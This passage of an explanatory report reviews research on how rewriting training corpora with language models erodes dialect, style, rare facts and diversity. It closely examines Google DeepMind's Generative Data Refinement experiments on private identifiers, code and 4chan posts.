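The classifiers were trained on abstracts as published, so some of the drop may have occurred because rewritten text was unfamiliar to them. A classifier trained on rewrites might recover traces that these missed. The experiment therefore shows that the clues became harder to use, but not how many were lost. The group labels are also estimates, based on authors' names and affiliations.

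Sourati and colleagues ran a comparable test on texts whose authors had answered psychological questionnaires. After rewriting, their classifiers' F1 scores fell by about six points on average for traits such as personality, political affiliation and gender. For age group, the score fell from 0.351 to 0.260, barely above the random baseline of 0.244. The classifiers also more often mistook authors for older people, men and Democrats. The errors would have been more evenly spread if rewriting had only weakened the clues to these traits.

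### Edits that change the meaning

All of this assumes that rewriting preserves the content. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, using 86 essays that students wrote in 2021 about self-driving cars. Each student had revised a draft after receiving comments from an expert. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, and compared each model's revision with the student's own. The instructions ranged from general revision to minimal edits to grammar corrections only.

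The students made small changes when they revised. On a measure of how much word frequencies differ between draft and revision, where zero means no difference, their revisions clustered between 0.2 and 0.3. Claude Haiku, which distorted the essays least of the three models, averaged 0.476 when asked for a general revision, and many of GPT-5-mini's essays exceeded 0.7. The models cut pronouns by 40 to 60 percent under the general instruction, and still cut them by 31 to 56 percent when the researchers asked for only the necessary corrections. The students' revisions typically changed the use of any part of speech by less than 5 percent.

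Abdulhai and colleagues compared the essays' meanings by converting them into vectors and plotting them in two dimensions. The students' revisions moved the essays short distances in different directions. The models' revisions moved them further, nearly all in the same direction, into a region that contained no human essays.

One student concluded that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku, asked to correct the grammar, wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reverses the student's reason. In another essay the student had listed four objections to the cars, including lost profit in other parts of the economy. GPT-5-mini's general revision replaced the list with a remark that the technology is imperfect and needs regulation.

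The paper gives examples of such reversals but doesn't count them, so it is unclear how common they are. The expert comments often concerned claims and evidence, so a model that received them had some reason to change the argument, even when told to fix only the grammar. The paper's best-known figure, a rise of nearly 70 percent in the share of essays that took a neutral position, comes from a separate experiment with 100 participants. It describes those who let a model generate much of their text, so it doesn't measure the effect of rewriting.

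### Few direct tests on dialect

Very little research measures how much dialect survives a rewriting pass. The closest study is *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?* (2026), which examines varieties of English from around the world. Under ordinary prompts, models erased 10.26 percent of what the paper calls cultural markers. By type, they erased 71.5 percent of pragmatic markers, which manage politeness and the relation between speakers, and 37.1 percent of lexical markers, or distinctive words. These figures must be calculated on different bases, because 71.5 and 37.1 can't average to 10.26, so the ranking of the two types is more informative than the percentages. A rewriter keeps an unusual noun more readily than an unusual way of softening a request, presumably because the noun looks like content and the softening looks like clutter. Explicitly instructing the models to preserve the markers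 cut the losses by 29 percent without reducing the measured similarity of meaning.

Most of the work on African American English doesn't measure rewriting. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) audits six instruction-tuned models. Five of them preferred the Standard American wording to "But I ain't doing no dishes", which came from a real tweet. This preference suggests that a model rewriting such text would shift it toward Standard American English, but it doesn't show how often. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) compares people's tweets with text that models generated in the dialect. The models tended to underuse its grammatical features.

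*Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) cites earlier work in which instructing a model to match the speaker's dialect made its output more stereotyped. It also cites a test in which models did considerably worse on versions of reasoning problems that people had rewritten in the dialect than on versions to which a program had added dialect features by rule. Rule-made dialect is evidently a poor substitute for dialect written by people, so software can't easily restore a corpus's lost dialect by adding the features back.

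None of this work measures the share of habitual "be" constructions that remain after a model cleans up a page. For now, the case for dialect loss in rewritten corpora rests on inference from preferences, generated text and the world-English results.

### Distinct word pairs in recycled web pages

In *Recycling the Web*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2025), at Meta and the University of Washington, measured variety in a corpus they had rewritten for training. Their method, ReWire, uses web pages that developers normally discard. Developers usually take pages that have passed some simple rules, score them with a quality classifier and keep the top tenth. ReWire instead rewrites the whole pool with Llama 3.3 70B, an instruction-tuned model. The prompt presents each page as a draft and tells the model to identify the draft's purpose, plan how an expert would achieve it, and then write an improved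 version. Another classifier picks the best tenth of the results, and the researchers mix these with the best tenth of the originals. About 82 percent of the rewritten documents in the mixture come from pages whose originals were not in the top tenth.

This gives the model much more freedom than paraphrasing does. The prompt asks for a version no shorter than the draft but tells the model to take details from it "whenever they are useful", so the model chooses which details to keep. For instance, it turned a page about surgery without blood transfusions into a smooth five-paragraph essay whose last paragraph began "In conclusion". It removed stray spam phrases in Serbian and added a point about complications from transfusions that was not in the original.

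To measure diversity, Nguyen and colleagues drew random samples of growing size from the original and rewritten collections and counted the distinct two-word sequences in each. Such a count rises quickly at first and then more slowly, as new text increasingly repeats pairs that have already occurred. If pair i has probability pᵢ, the expected number of distinct pairs among n independent draws is

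D(n) = Σᵢ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ].

A common pair soon contributes its full 1 to the sum, so once the sample is large, nearly all further growth comes from rare pairs. The slope of the curve therefore roughly measures how much of the tail a collection contains.

Original web text was the most diverse, whether the researchers compared equal numbers of documents or equal numbers of tokens. With equal numbers of documents, ReWire's output was about as diverse as Wikipedia-style rephrasing, and both were more diverse than question-and-answer pairs and extracted lists of knowledge. With equal numbers of tokens, ReWire came a close second to the original text, so much of its deficit per document comes from its documents being shorter. The selected originals averaged 1,451 tokens and the selected rewrites 719. The medians were much closer, 764 and 695, because a small number of very long originals pull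 up the average. Those long documents are at particular risk of losing content, since the program capped each output at 8,192 tokens, including reasoning, and the longest original had about 178,000.

The comparison has two weaknesses as evidence of lost content. The selected originals and selected rewrites have only about 18 percent of their documents in common, so the gap reflects the filters as well as the rewriter. ReWire's filter was also trained partly on instructions and answers written by language models as examples of good text, so it probably favours conventional prose.

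The other weakness of counting distinct word pairs is that the count includes nonsense. One page in the pool was spam that repeated "insert excel into onenote" among strings of random dictionary words, such as "sympetalous" and "hepatized". By this measure, the page is very diverse. ReWire turned it into a clear guide to inserting spreadsheets, and no legitimate content was lost. Most such pages would not reach the top tenth of the originals, but a lower count still can't by itself prove that rewriting has removed legitimate content.

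Nguyen and colleagues compared the meaning of 1,000 pages with that of their rewrites. Among the pairs with low similarity, they found originals that were very short or that contained many loosely related items, such as product listings. Product listings are legitimate documents, and their details are real. The rewriter generated new content for such pages, so an unusual type of document tended to become an ordinary one.

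### Why rewriters choose similar wordings

Some of the narrowing begins before anyone trains a model to follow instructions. In *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, Wu and Farnia (2026) gave models from three families with public training text the first few tokens of passages from that text, then compared the models' continuations with the real ones. For the OLMo family, the real text contained the equivalent of 339 distinguishable continuations. The model produced 297 when it drew tokens from its full range of probabilities, 287 with top-p sampling and 219 when it always took the likeliest token. Cutting off improbable tokens makes the narrowing worse, but all three families produced less variety than their training text even without it.

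Further training removes much more. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, traced the loss through Olmo 3, a model family whose developers released a copy after each training stage. For every prompt in 15 sets of tasks, they sampled 16 answers and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The Think version reasons at length before answering, the Instruct version answers directly, and RL-Zero skips the first two stages. The table gives the change at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's variety.

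| Version | Imitating example answers | Learning from preferred answers | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The Think version imitated examples from only two teacher models and lost most of its variety at that stage. The Instruct version learned from a broader set of sources and kept more at that stage, but lost more when it later learned from pairs of better and worse answers. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the composition of the training data largely determines when the loss happens. Stopping the Think models from reasoning before they answered did not bring the variety back, so the narrowing is in the weights. Some of the loss is welcome, because a model that makes fewer mistakes also gives fewer different answers. But on a test of following precise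 instructions, 83 percent of the drop remained after the researchers discarded the wrong answers.

These results explain less about rewriting than they seem to. The loss was one of meaning, while variety of wording often held steady or rose. On story prompts, the Think version's score for lexical diversity climbed from 0.23 to 0.80 as its semantic score fell from 0.54 to 0.20. And 16 answers to one prompt are a different thing from one rewrite each of 16 documents. Entropy, written H, measures how varied a collection is, and for source documents X and rewrites Y it splits into two parts:

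H(Y) = I(X;Y) + H(Y|X).

Rewrites vary partly because their sources differ and partly because the rewriter can produce different outputs from the same source. The Olmo 3 experiment bears on the second kind of variety. A rewriter with only one possible output for each page could still keep all the pages distinct.

Rewriting reduces the variety in source texts when the rewriter applies the same few preferred wordings to very different sources. In the style studies, spoken and formal narratives converged on a common register, and essays shifted in a shared direction. *The Generator-Eraser Paradox* (2026), a set of guidelines for people who build dialect collections, suggests a plausible cause. Models learn mostly from prestige varieties of a language, so they assign higher probability to standard forms, and their output drifts toward those forms unless the instruction keeps it close to the source.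 Spelling drifts too, even though spelling in a dialect without a written standard may record how people pronounce a word. Training on polished, highly rated answers would probably strengthen this drift.

### Paraphrasing the same text again and again

If a model tends toward certain wordings, repeated rewriting should reveal them. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had a range of models paraphrase 1,000 English sentences, then paraphrase the results, for 15 rounds. Each version came to closely resemble the one two rounds earlier, although a long sentence has so many possible paraphrases that the wording could in principle have kept changing without repeating.

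The researchers measured this with an edit distance d, the share of characters that one would have to change to turn one text into another. If Tᵢ is the text after round i and there are M rounds, their score is

τ = 1 − (1/(M − 2)) Σ d(Tᵢ, Tᵢ₋₂), summed from i = 3 to M.

A score of 1 means the text alternates perfectly between two versions. Llama 3 70B scored 0.60, GPT-4o 0.81 and Qwen2.5-7B 0.86. Instructing GPT-4o-mini to vary grammar and syntax lowered its score on longer passages only from 0.80 to 0.67. At 0.67, versions two rounds apart differed by just 0.33 on average, while a direct paraphrase differed from its source by 0.68.

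One of the sentences described the filibuster in the US Senate as a check that stops 51 senators from "steamrolling the opposition". By the seventh round, the phrase had become "dominating the minority". The eighth round changed the verb to "overpowering", and the ninth changed it back to "dominating". All of these versions kept the number 51 but lost the original, more vivid verb. This fits the expectation that a rewriter does best with content it can copy and worst where the instruction leaves it a choice.

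The paraphrases alternate because if B is a good paraphrase of A, then A is a good paraphrase of B, so a model that must change the wording each time can go back and forth between the two. Polishing texts, clarifying them, and translating them into another language and back produced similar cycles. The cycles continued when four different models took turns, and the other models' paraphrases became more and more predictable to one of the models as the rounds went on. Different companies' models apparently tend toward the same wording, just as they tend to leave the same things out of a summary.

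Wang and colleagues replaced 5 percent of the words with synonyms between rounds, and this hardly disturbed the cycle. They infer that after the first paraphrase, models mostly swap one word or phrase for another. Most of the restructuring would then happen in the first round, which is the most useful detail for rare content. The design exaggerates the convergence, however, because the program sampled ten candidates at each round and kept the most probable. Picking one at random weakened the cycle. The score also compares each text with its own earlier versions, so it doesn't show whether two different source sentences end up the same.

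Longer chains of rewrites also damage content. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters rephrase 30 news texts for up to 100 rounds, telling them each time to preserve the full meaning. Word overlap with the original fell fast, while factual accuracy fell more steadily and had not clearly levelled off by the hundredth round. Chains that passed a text among all three models did worst.

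Most of the researchers' experiments translated text out of English and back, which makes errors easier to see. One text was a report that a lorry driver had been fined after slabs fell from his vehicle. In the version after ten rounds of translation into Thai and back, a bus was fined, and in the version after a hundred, a small car was compensated. Translating through French did far less harm. With the temperature set almost to zero, accuracy in the French chain slipped in the first two rounds and then held steady. Stricter instructions also slowed the loss.

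The accuracy score checks each small claim in the rewritten text against the original, so it catches inventions and distortions but not omissions. A rewrite that dropped half of the facts and stated the rest correctly would get full marks. Mohamed and colleagues also acknowledge that their texts may not contain the rare information typical of specialised fields. The chains therefore show how errors build up but provide little evidence about how minor facts go missing.

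### Web text that a model has already written

Training text may realistically go through a model two or three times, though no developer rewrites a corpus 100 times. Much of the text that a rewriter receives has already been through a model. Abdulhai and colleagues cite an analysis in which detection software classed 21 percent of 75,000 peer reviews for a major AI conference in 2026 as machine-generated. Utami and Sasano cite an estimate of 22 percent for model-modified content in computer science papers. Vanmassenhove (2025) notes in *Losing our Tail, Again* that machines have also translated a substantial portion of the web's multilingual content.

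Writing on human platforms has narrowed in style over the same period, though the trend began before language models contributed to it. Sourati and colleagues found that the variance of writing complexity in Reddit stories, local news articles and research abstracts declined after ChatGPT's release. But the decline in abstracts had started earlier, and in local news the amount of AI-written text did not significantly predict the decline. Utami and Sasano's classifiers were less accurate on abstracts from 2016 to 2022 than on those up to 2015, and the further drop on abstracts from 2023 onward was smaller. The researchers suspect that neural machine translation, which became widely available around 2016, caused the first drop.

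The right-hand column of Utami and Sasano's table is the closest thing to a test of a second pass on real text. The abstracts from 2023 to 2025 had weaker traces of their writers' native languages before rewriting, and an unknown share of them had already been written with a model's help. Rewriting still cut the scores by 0.20 to 0.26, so a later rewrite can erase traces that remain after a first round of polishing.

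### When form is the content

Rewriting can narrow style while preserving meaning, and a developer who wants a model to know chemistry may not care how many styles the chemistry is written in. In the experiment on posts and abstracts, 87 percent of the similarity scores between original and rewrite were above 0.95, on a scale where 1 means identical vectors. Sourati and colleagues take this as a sign that the core content remained.

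The rewritten texts were probably still about the same things, but similarity scores can miss finer changes in meaning. The student's sentence about perks and cons shares its topic and most of its words with the version that reversed it, so a score for the whole essay would barely change. The scores also need a baseline, such as the random pairs of pages that Nguyen and colleagues compared, because without one a reader can't tell how high 0.95 is. Abdulhai and colleagues used a stricter standard, the distance the author moved when revising the same draft, and found that the models moved too far, which is compatible with the high similarity scores.

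The reply fails altogether for content whose form carries the information. Vanmassenhove gives the example of the French word *présidentes*, the plural for presidents who are all women. Machine translation systems already favoured the masculine *président* when they translated the English word, and *présidentes* disappeared in experiments that trained systems repeatedly on translated text. Vanmassenhove argues that such forms carry grammatical precision and social meaning, and that models discard them along with genuine noise because both are improbable. The habitual "be", the politeness markers that rewriting removes from world Englishes, and the layout of a product listing are similar cases. Even if a corpus keeps every proposition, losing these forms removes information that some users of the language need a model to understand.

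If a developer rewrites text to protect privacy, some of these losses may be welcome, such as weaker clues to an author's age or native language. Sourati and colleagues mention the lower risk of surveillance. But removing dialect features for privacy can also remove meaning, because the same verb form can both mark an action as habitual and reveal which community the writer comes from.

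## Google DeepMind's rewriting of private data and 4chan posts

Google DeepMind has made the fullest case for cleaning sensitive text by rewriting it. Jiang and colleagues published their method, Generative Data Refinement, in September 2025 and tested it on personal identifiers, company records, computer code and posts from 4chan, an anonymous message board. They argue that a capable rewriter can remove private or toxic content and still keep the variety of the original text, which critics fear rewriting would reduce.

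The method's objective has a short formal statement. Let h(y) be 1 if a text y meets the developer's criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and let Δ(x, y) be the distance between a source document x and its rewrite y. The rewrite should satisfy

h(y) = 1, with Δ(x, y) as small as possible.

If a document already meets the criterion, the best rewrite leaves it unchanged, at distance zero, so any change is an error by the method's own standard. In their experiments, however, Jiang and colleagues did not choose a particular distance or measure one. They relied on the wording of the language model's prompt to keep the changes small.

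The Google DeepMind researchers contrast their method with differential privacy, which adds random noise during training to limit how much any one person's data can influence the model. If two datasets differ only in one person's data, the probability of any training outcome can differ between them by a factor of at most e^ε, where ε is a small number. This limit doesn't distinguish private facts from rare ones. If one gardener's posts are the only source for the yield of an old apple variety, the limit applies to the yield as much as to the gardener's phone number. Differential privacy also gives little protection to a company secret that appears in many employees' emails, because removing one person's emails leaves the secret in all the others. A rewriter that understands context could in principle delete the secret everywhere and keep the apple's yield, but without any mathematical guarantee.

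### Private numbers and harmless ones

For the main privacy test, Jiang and colleagues used a program to generate realistic identifiers in 108 categories, such as Canadian driver's licence numbers with valid check digits. They inserted these into sentences that Gemini Pro 1.5, a Google model, had written to leak such information. Most of the identifiers were numbers, and they also put the same digits into harmless sentences. For example, a payment card number became the number of pen strokes in an artwork. The full set had more than 20,000 sentences.

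The rewriter was also Gemini Pro 1.5, with one prompt for all categories. The baseline was a commercial service that combines many specialised detectors, most of them based on fixed patterns and keywords. Recall is the share of private strings that the rewriter replaced or the service flagged. Precision is the share of replaced or flagged strings that were private.

| Method | Recall | Precision |
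|---|---|---|
| Commercial detector | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Rewriter | 0.99 | 0.80 |

Recall matters most for privacy, but precision shows the harm to legitimate content. A precision of 0.80 means that one in five of the rewriter's changes hit a harmless number. That is different from the share of harmless numbers that it changed, which is the more useful figure here. Each private number had one harmless counterpart, so if r is the recall and f the share of harmless numbers altered, precision is r/(r + f). Solving for f gives

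f = r(1 − precision)/precision = 0.99 × 0.20/0.80 ≈ 0.25.

By this estimate, the rewriter altered about a quarter of the harmless numbers, and the detector flagged about half of them. The estimate is rough because the published recall also covers identifiers that contain letters, and those had no harmless counterparts.

Precision also depends on the proportion of numbers that are private. If harmless numbers of this kind outnumbered private ones by nine to one, the same error rates would give the rewriter a precision of only 31 percent. The test sentences were unusually confusing, however, because each harmless number had the format of a real identifier. A rewriter would probably make fewer mistakes with ordinary prices and dates. The numbers most at risk are long and unfamiliar, like the catalogue number of a museum specimen or a precise astronomical measurement, and many of these appear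 in only one or two documents. The errors happened even though the prompt listed scientific measurements and statistics as things that look private but aren't.

The rewriter replaced identifiers with obvious placeholders such as 12345678910. If it did the same to a measurement, the sentence would remain in the corpus with a false value, which can do more damage than a missing one.

The precision score covers only numbers, so it doesn't measure how the rewriter handles harmless names. The rewriter has to infer whether a name belongs to a public figure from the context and what it learned in training. It will classify a famous author correctly, but it may misclassify the little-known winner of a 1931 literary prize as a private person. Such errors would mostly affect rare content, and the benchmark has no sentences that could reveal them.

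The published examples show that a rewriter can make very small changes. In a sentence about a forgotten password, it replaced the password and left "Ugh", "Don't judge me!" and "lol" untouched. It returned a remark beginning "Dude, this galaxy has, like" word for word. Models can therefore preserve informal writing, at least when the text is one sentence long and the task is to replace a single string.

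### Cheaper rewriters make more false alarms

Jiang and colleagues estimate that rewriting a whole corpus with a large model takes, in the worst case, about a third of the computation of a full training run on the same data. A developer can reuse the rewritten data in later runs, but the computation required is still a reason to choose a smaller model.

Google DeepMind also tried four smaller models with the same prompt. Their recall was close to that of Gemini Pro 1.5, but their precision was significantly lower, meaning they altered many more harmless numbers. A developer who checked only for leaked identifiers would conclude that the smaller models worked about as well.

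Adding worked examples to the prompt steadily improved recall. But when every example contained private data, precision began to fall after two examples for Gemini Pro 1.5 and after eight for Flash 8B, a much smaller Gemini model. These examples showed only texts that needed a change, which presumably made the rewriter more likely to change texts that didn't. Jiang and colleagues reversed the decline by making half of the examples harmless sentences that the rewriter should leave unchanged.

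Further training on 10,000 sentences with private data worked even better, raising Flash 8B above Gemini Pro 1.5 in both recall and precision. But the same procedure had produced the training and test sentences, so the small model may have learned the benchmark's style as well as the general task. The result shows that training can fix low precision in small rewriters for a known kind of text, but rare documents are by definition hard to collect in the thousands for such training.

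### Public and private facts about invented companies

Jiang and colleagues tested whether a model can still learn from the rewritten data. They had an earlier Gemini model invent 10,000 companies, each with a current and an incoming chief executive, and declared the incoming executive private and everything else public. They turned the records into questions and answers, then trained small Gemini models on the original data, the rewritten data or data redacted by the commercial detector. The table shows the share of questions each trained model answered correctly.

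| Training data | Public facts | Private facts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Rewritten | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Redacted by the detector | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The detector removed anything that looked like a person's name, private or not, and the model trained on its output learned nothing useful. The comparison is strong evidence that rewriting can preserve legitimate content that a crude filter removes.

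Jiang and colleagues call the scores of 0.32 and 0.25 comparable, but the model trained on rewritten data gave 22 percent fewer correct answers about public facts. If altered public facts caused the whole drop, the rewriter would have had to corrupt about 22 percent of them. Jiang and colleagues didn't count such changes, and ordinary variation between training runs could explain part of the drop. In one published example, the rewriter replaced the name of Anantara Consulting's incoming executive, as instructed, but also added a hyphen to the company's name, which was public information.

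This experiment tests rare facts better than most because the companies are fictional, so the trained model couldn't have known the answers beforehand. But the companies all came from the same prompt and have the same kind of record, so they don't vary in rarity, and the result can't show whether a rewriter treats obscure facts worse than familiar ones. The task was also unusually clear, because the prompt specified which executive was private and a short question-and-answer pair contains little else to omit. With a long email thread, the rewriter would have to judge dozens of details without such guidance.

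The prompt for this test required realistic replacements instead of placeholders. The rewriter changed Samuel Chen, the incoming executive of Anantara Consulting, to Isabella Rodriguez, replacing a private fact with a plausible false one. This is harmless in a made-up dataset, but a model trained on a real corpus rewritten this way could learn the replacement as true. If the rewriter wrongly treated the 1931 prize winner as private, the corpus would name the wrong winner, and nothing in the text would reveal the change.

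### Computer code

Jiang and colleagues then applied the method to 1.2 million lines of code from 479 open-source projects. Code can contain passwords, email addresses and access keys. Developers often discard any file that a detector flags for such content, so one false alarm can remove a whole file of legitimate code.

Human experts had marked the lines that contained private data. The rewriter and the detector both agreed closely with the experts on which projects contained such data, but the detector also flagged many clean projects. On individual lines, the rewriter agreed closely with the experts about both private and harmless ones, while the detector missed many of the private ones. It is therefore much better to rewrite an unusual program that contains one password than to discard the file.

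The rewriter sometimes damaged a document with a small edit. Although its prompt prohibited replacing the names of variables, which are labels for stored values, in one case it replaced the variable holding a user's password with "abcdef", so the program would no longer work. Jiang and colleagues describe such errors as relatively rare and note that automatic code checkers can catch many of them. Ordinary prose has no equivalent check, since a sentence in a parish history is still grammatical when its date is wrong.

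The expert labels were also imperfect. Some of the rewriter's apparent false alarms were private strings that the experts had missed. The experts also marked as private a line that refers to a software library and contains a value called PublicKeyToken, which is a published identifier, not a secret. The rewriter replaced the token, which can stop a program from finding the library. The scoring counted this damage to legitimate content as a correct edit, and the paper presents the example as a success. Agreement with human labels is therefore only an approximate measure of what a rewriter preserves.

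### Cleaning up posts from 4chan

Removing toxicity usually takes more rewriting than replacing an identifier, because an insult can run through a whole sentence. Jiang and colleagues sampled 100,000 discussions from a collection of posts on /pol/, 4chan's politics board, which is notorious for racist, sexist and obscene posts. They took one message and one reply from each discussion and had Gemini Pro 1.5 rewrite the pair, with instructions to keep as much detail as possible, preserve any true facts and retain the "colloquial flavor" of the messages.

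The Perspective API, an automatic scoring service, rated toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1. The original posts averaged 0.19, the rewrites averaged 0.13, and conversations that the same model generated without source texts averaged 0.14. The rewriting worked by this measure, but toxicity scores don't show what else changed.

The published examples suggest that rewriting removed a lot from the posts. One post began with "the people wanted brexit", followed by abuse, and became "People voted for Brexit." The reply to it asked about "lolbertarians", a mocking name for libertarians, which the rewrite replaced with the standard word. That loss may be intended, since removing mockery arguably serves the purpose of the rewriting.

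Another rewrite changes the meaning of an exchange. In the original, a poster accused someone of seeming to want the country "swarmed by foreigners". In the rewrite, the poster tells that person, "It seems as though you are concerned about immigration", so someone accused of welcoming immigration is now described as worried about it. The rewrite also removes the argumentative tone by changing the reply's sarcastic opening, "Oh yeah righto", to "I understand your concern."

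Researchers found a related fault when they used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to rewrite posts for *AraDetox* (2026), a collection of cleaned-up Arabic posts in several dialects. The models sometimes described a post instead of rewriting it in its author's voice. The researchers rejected these outputs and had the models try again. Newer models can evidently still make this mistake, and a developer processing millions of posts would need an automatic way to catch it.

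The rewriter most clearly violated the method's own objective on a post with nothing toxic in it. The post said that even the most efficient electric motors "do not hold a candle to diesel" for torque, and added "maybe in another few years". The rewriter changed this to say that electric motors currently produce less torque but that "the technology is improving rapidly". The post already met the criterion, so the smallest possible change was no change. Instead, the rewriter removed an idiom, dropped the reference to the most efficient motors and turned a guess about the future into a claim about the present.

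These few examples show the drift toward a neutral register that the style studies measured, even though the instruction explicitly asked for colloquial language. They are too few to show how often this happens. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026), which also rewrites a corpus before training, leaves the same uncertainty about faithfulness because it relied mainly on automatic measures of text quality.

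### A quiz written by the rewriter

Jiang and colleagues used a 5,000-question quiz to test whether facts survived the detoxification. After they trained Flash 8B on the rewritten posts, it answered 92 percent correctly. They report a lower score before this training. A machine-generated online summary of the paper gives the earlier score as 88 percent. That figure is unconfirmed and may be a mix-up, because 0.88 is also a combined score for precision and recall in the main privacy test. If it is right, training on the posts added only about 200 correct answers.

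A model can answer some of the sample questions without reading 4chan, so a high starting score would be unsurprising. For example, one asks which restaurant has the Grand Slam menu (Denny's), and another asks whether recreational marijuana is legal in California. Four of the six published questions need only a yes or no, so guessing would often succeed. The quiz can therefore show that the model retained common knowledge, but it is a poor test of whether the model learned obscure facts from the posts.

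A more basic problem is that the rewriter wrote the quiz questions itself. In a single response, it listed the true facts in a pair of messages, wrote a question and answer for each fact, and then rewrote the messages under instructions to preserve those facts. The quiz therefore covered only facts the rewriter had been told to keep, and losing a detail it hadn't listed couldn't lower the score.

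Suppose that the rewriter notices a share a of the facts, keeps a share k₁ of those and keeps a share k₀ of the facts it overlooks. Fact coverage is then

a·k₁ + (1 − a)·k₀.

At best, the quiz measures k₁, the fraction of noticed facts that the rewriter kept. If the rewriter noticed 60 percent of the facts, kept 95 percent of those and kept 40 percent of the rest, preservation would look almost perfect on the quiz, but true coverage would be 73 percent. These numbers are hypothetical, because nobody has measured a (the fraction of facts noticed) or k₀ (the fraction of unnoticed facts kept) for the 4chan posts.

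The rewriter also had to identify which statements were true. It can confirm a well-known fact from its training, but it may be unable to recognise an obscure one. The facts missing from the quiz are therefore likely to be rarer than those in it. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem in their work on Wikipedia by checking rewrites against facts taken from the source articles.

The experiment also had no model trained on the original posts. The test with invented companies did include a model trained on the original data, so it could measure a drop from 0.32 to 0.25. Without that comparison, even a much harder quiz couldn't show whether a model missed something because rewriting had removed it or because the model wouldn't have learned it from the original posts either.

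There is some evidence that the rewrites kept some of the style of human writing. Gemini Pro 1.5 judged whether replies came from a machine. Before Flash 8B was trained on the rewritten posts, the judge missed 4.2 percent of its replies. After training, the judge still caught most of them but missed 31 percent. The rewritten posts were evidently less uniform in style than the model's normal output.

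### The argument that real sources preserve diversity

The strongest argument for this method is variety, because a rewriter takes its subjects from the source corpus instead of generating familiar ones itself. If someone on 4chan argued about diesel torque, the rewritten corpus contains an exchange about diesel torque, whether or not the model would have produced that subject on its own. Jiang and colleagues call the result grounded synthetic data, meaning synthetic text tied to real examples.

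Google DeepMind's comparison dataset shows how hard it is to get variety from a prompt alone. The researchers had Gemini Pro 1.5 generate 100,000 conversations without sources and told it to be "creative and unpredictable" and to consider niche interests. They also banned thumb wrestling as a topic and discouraged competitive hobbies, presumably because the model kept returning to them. Real posts supply varied subjects without a list of banned topics, which can only cover repetition that someone has already noticed.

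Without rewriting, developers would have to leave much of the sensitive text out of training. If a rewrite keeps three quarters of the rare facts in such a document, the corpus gains facts it would otherwise lack. A developer who can't lawfully or safely use the original also can't mix it back in to recover the rest. The method's losses matter most when a developer rewrites text that was already fit for training.

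To measure variety, Jiang and colleagues took 10,000 texts from each collection and compared them in pairs. They calculated the average overlap in two-word sequences (ROUGE-2) and the average distance between vectors representing the texts' meanings. Less overlap and greater distance mean more variety.

| Collection | Average word-pair overlap | Average distance in meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Original posts | 0.0037 | 1 |
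| Rewritten posts | 0.0038 | 1.1 |
| Text generated without sources | 0.012 | 0.99 |

The rewritten posts overlapped with one another hardly more than the originals did, while the text generated without sources overlapped about three times as much. On a two-dimensional map of the vectors, the generated conversations formed several dense clusters, and the rewritten posts spread out much as the originals did. This is good evidence that rewriting avoids the severe narrowing of topics that comes from generating text without sources.

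### Why average similarity barely registers the tail

The same figures say very little about rare content. If rewriting alters a share ε of the texts, the share of pairs that include at least one altered text is

1 − (1 − ε)² = 2ε − ε².

For ε = 1 percent, that is 1.99 percent of the pairs. The other 98 percent are unchanged and largely determine the average.

In an extreme case, the rewriter might turn 100 of the 10,000 sampled texts, all in a rare dialect, into the same sentence. Pairs within that group would then overlap completely, but they make up only about 0.01 percent of all pairs, so they would raise the average overlap by 0.0001. If nothing else changed, the score would rise from 0.0037 to 0.0038, which is the difference in the table. There is no reason to think this happened to the 4chan posts, but readers can't tell from the published figures whether it did or whether the rewrite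 preserved the rare texts almost perfectly.

The table contains an example of this weakness. The average distance in meaning was 0.99 for the text generated without sources and 1 for the original posts, so the two collections look about equally varied. But Jiang and colleagues saw dense clusters in the map of the generated text and took them as a sign of collapse. Distances between clusters can keep the average high even when the texts within each cluster are nearly alike.

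The average overlap between posts can also stay level when one kind of repetition replaces another. The original posts share stock insults. Rewriting removes these but may add stock politeness, such as "I understand your concern" and "I disagree with your assessment", which could leave the overlap about the same. The average distance in meaning between posts increases after rewriting, but this might be because rewriting removes abuse that many posts had in common, so it doesn't show that any rare content survived.

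Rewritten text can differ from its source in ways that such averages miss. *Refinement Provenance Inference* (2026) reports that the probabilities a trained model assigns to words reveal whether another language model had rewritten its training prompts, even when the rewriter was not one of the models used to build the test. Rewriting evidently leaves a regular pattern that training passes on, but this doesn't identify which content was lost.

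Comparing each source text with its rewrite would be more informative than comparing random texts with each other. The comparison could count the facts, dialect forms or layouts that disappeared, and report rare ones separately.

### Replacement and redaction in later studies

No independent team appears to have repeated these experiments. *Data Darwinism Part II* (2026), a paper on using AI to improve training data preparation, cites the method but doesn't test it. The closest evidence comes from studies of anonymization, most of which concern text given to an already trained model rather than training data.

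Some studies support replacing private details rather than deleting them. In *Anonymous-by-Construction* (2026), language models substituted invented details for real ones in conversations, and factual question answering still scored between 0.93 and 0.96. A method that only deleted words had to remove so many to protect privacy that the text became much less useful. *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (2026) found that models did better when each name had its own stand-in than when names were blacked out or replaced with general terms. Distinct stand-ins let a reader follow who did what without knowing who the people are.

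The same study found a severe drop on a test that required models to retrieve exact details from documents. One would expect this if the stand-ins preserve a text's structure but lose its specific facts. A model trained on such a text could learn how a contract dispute unfolds, but not who the parties were.

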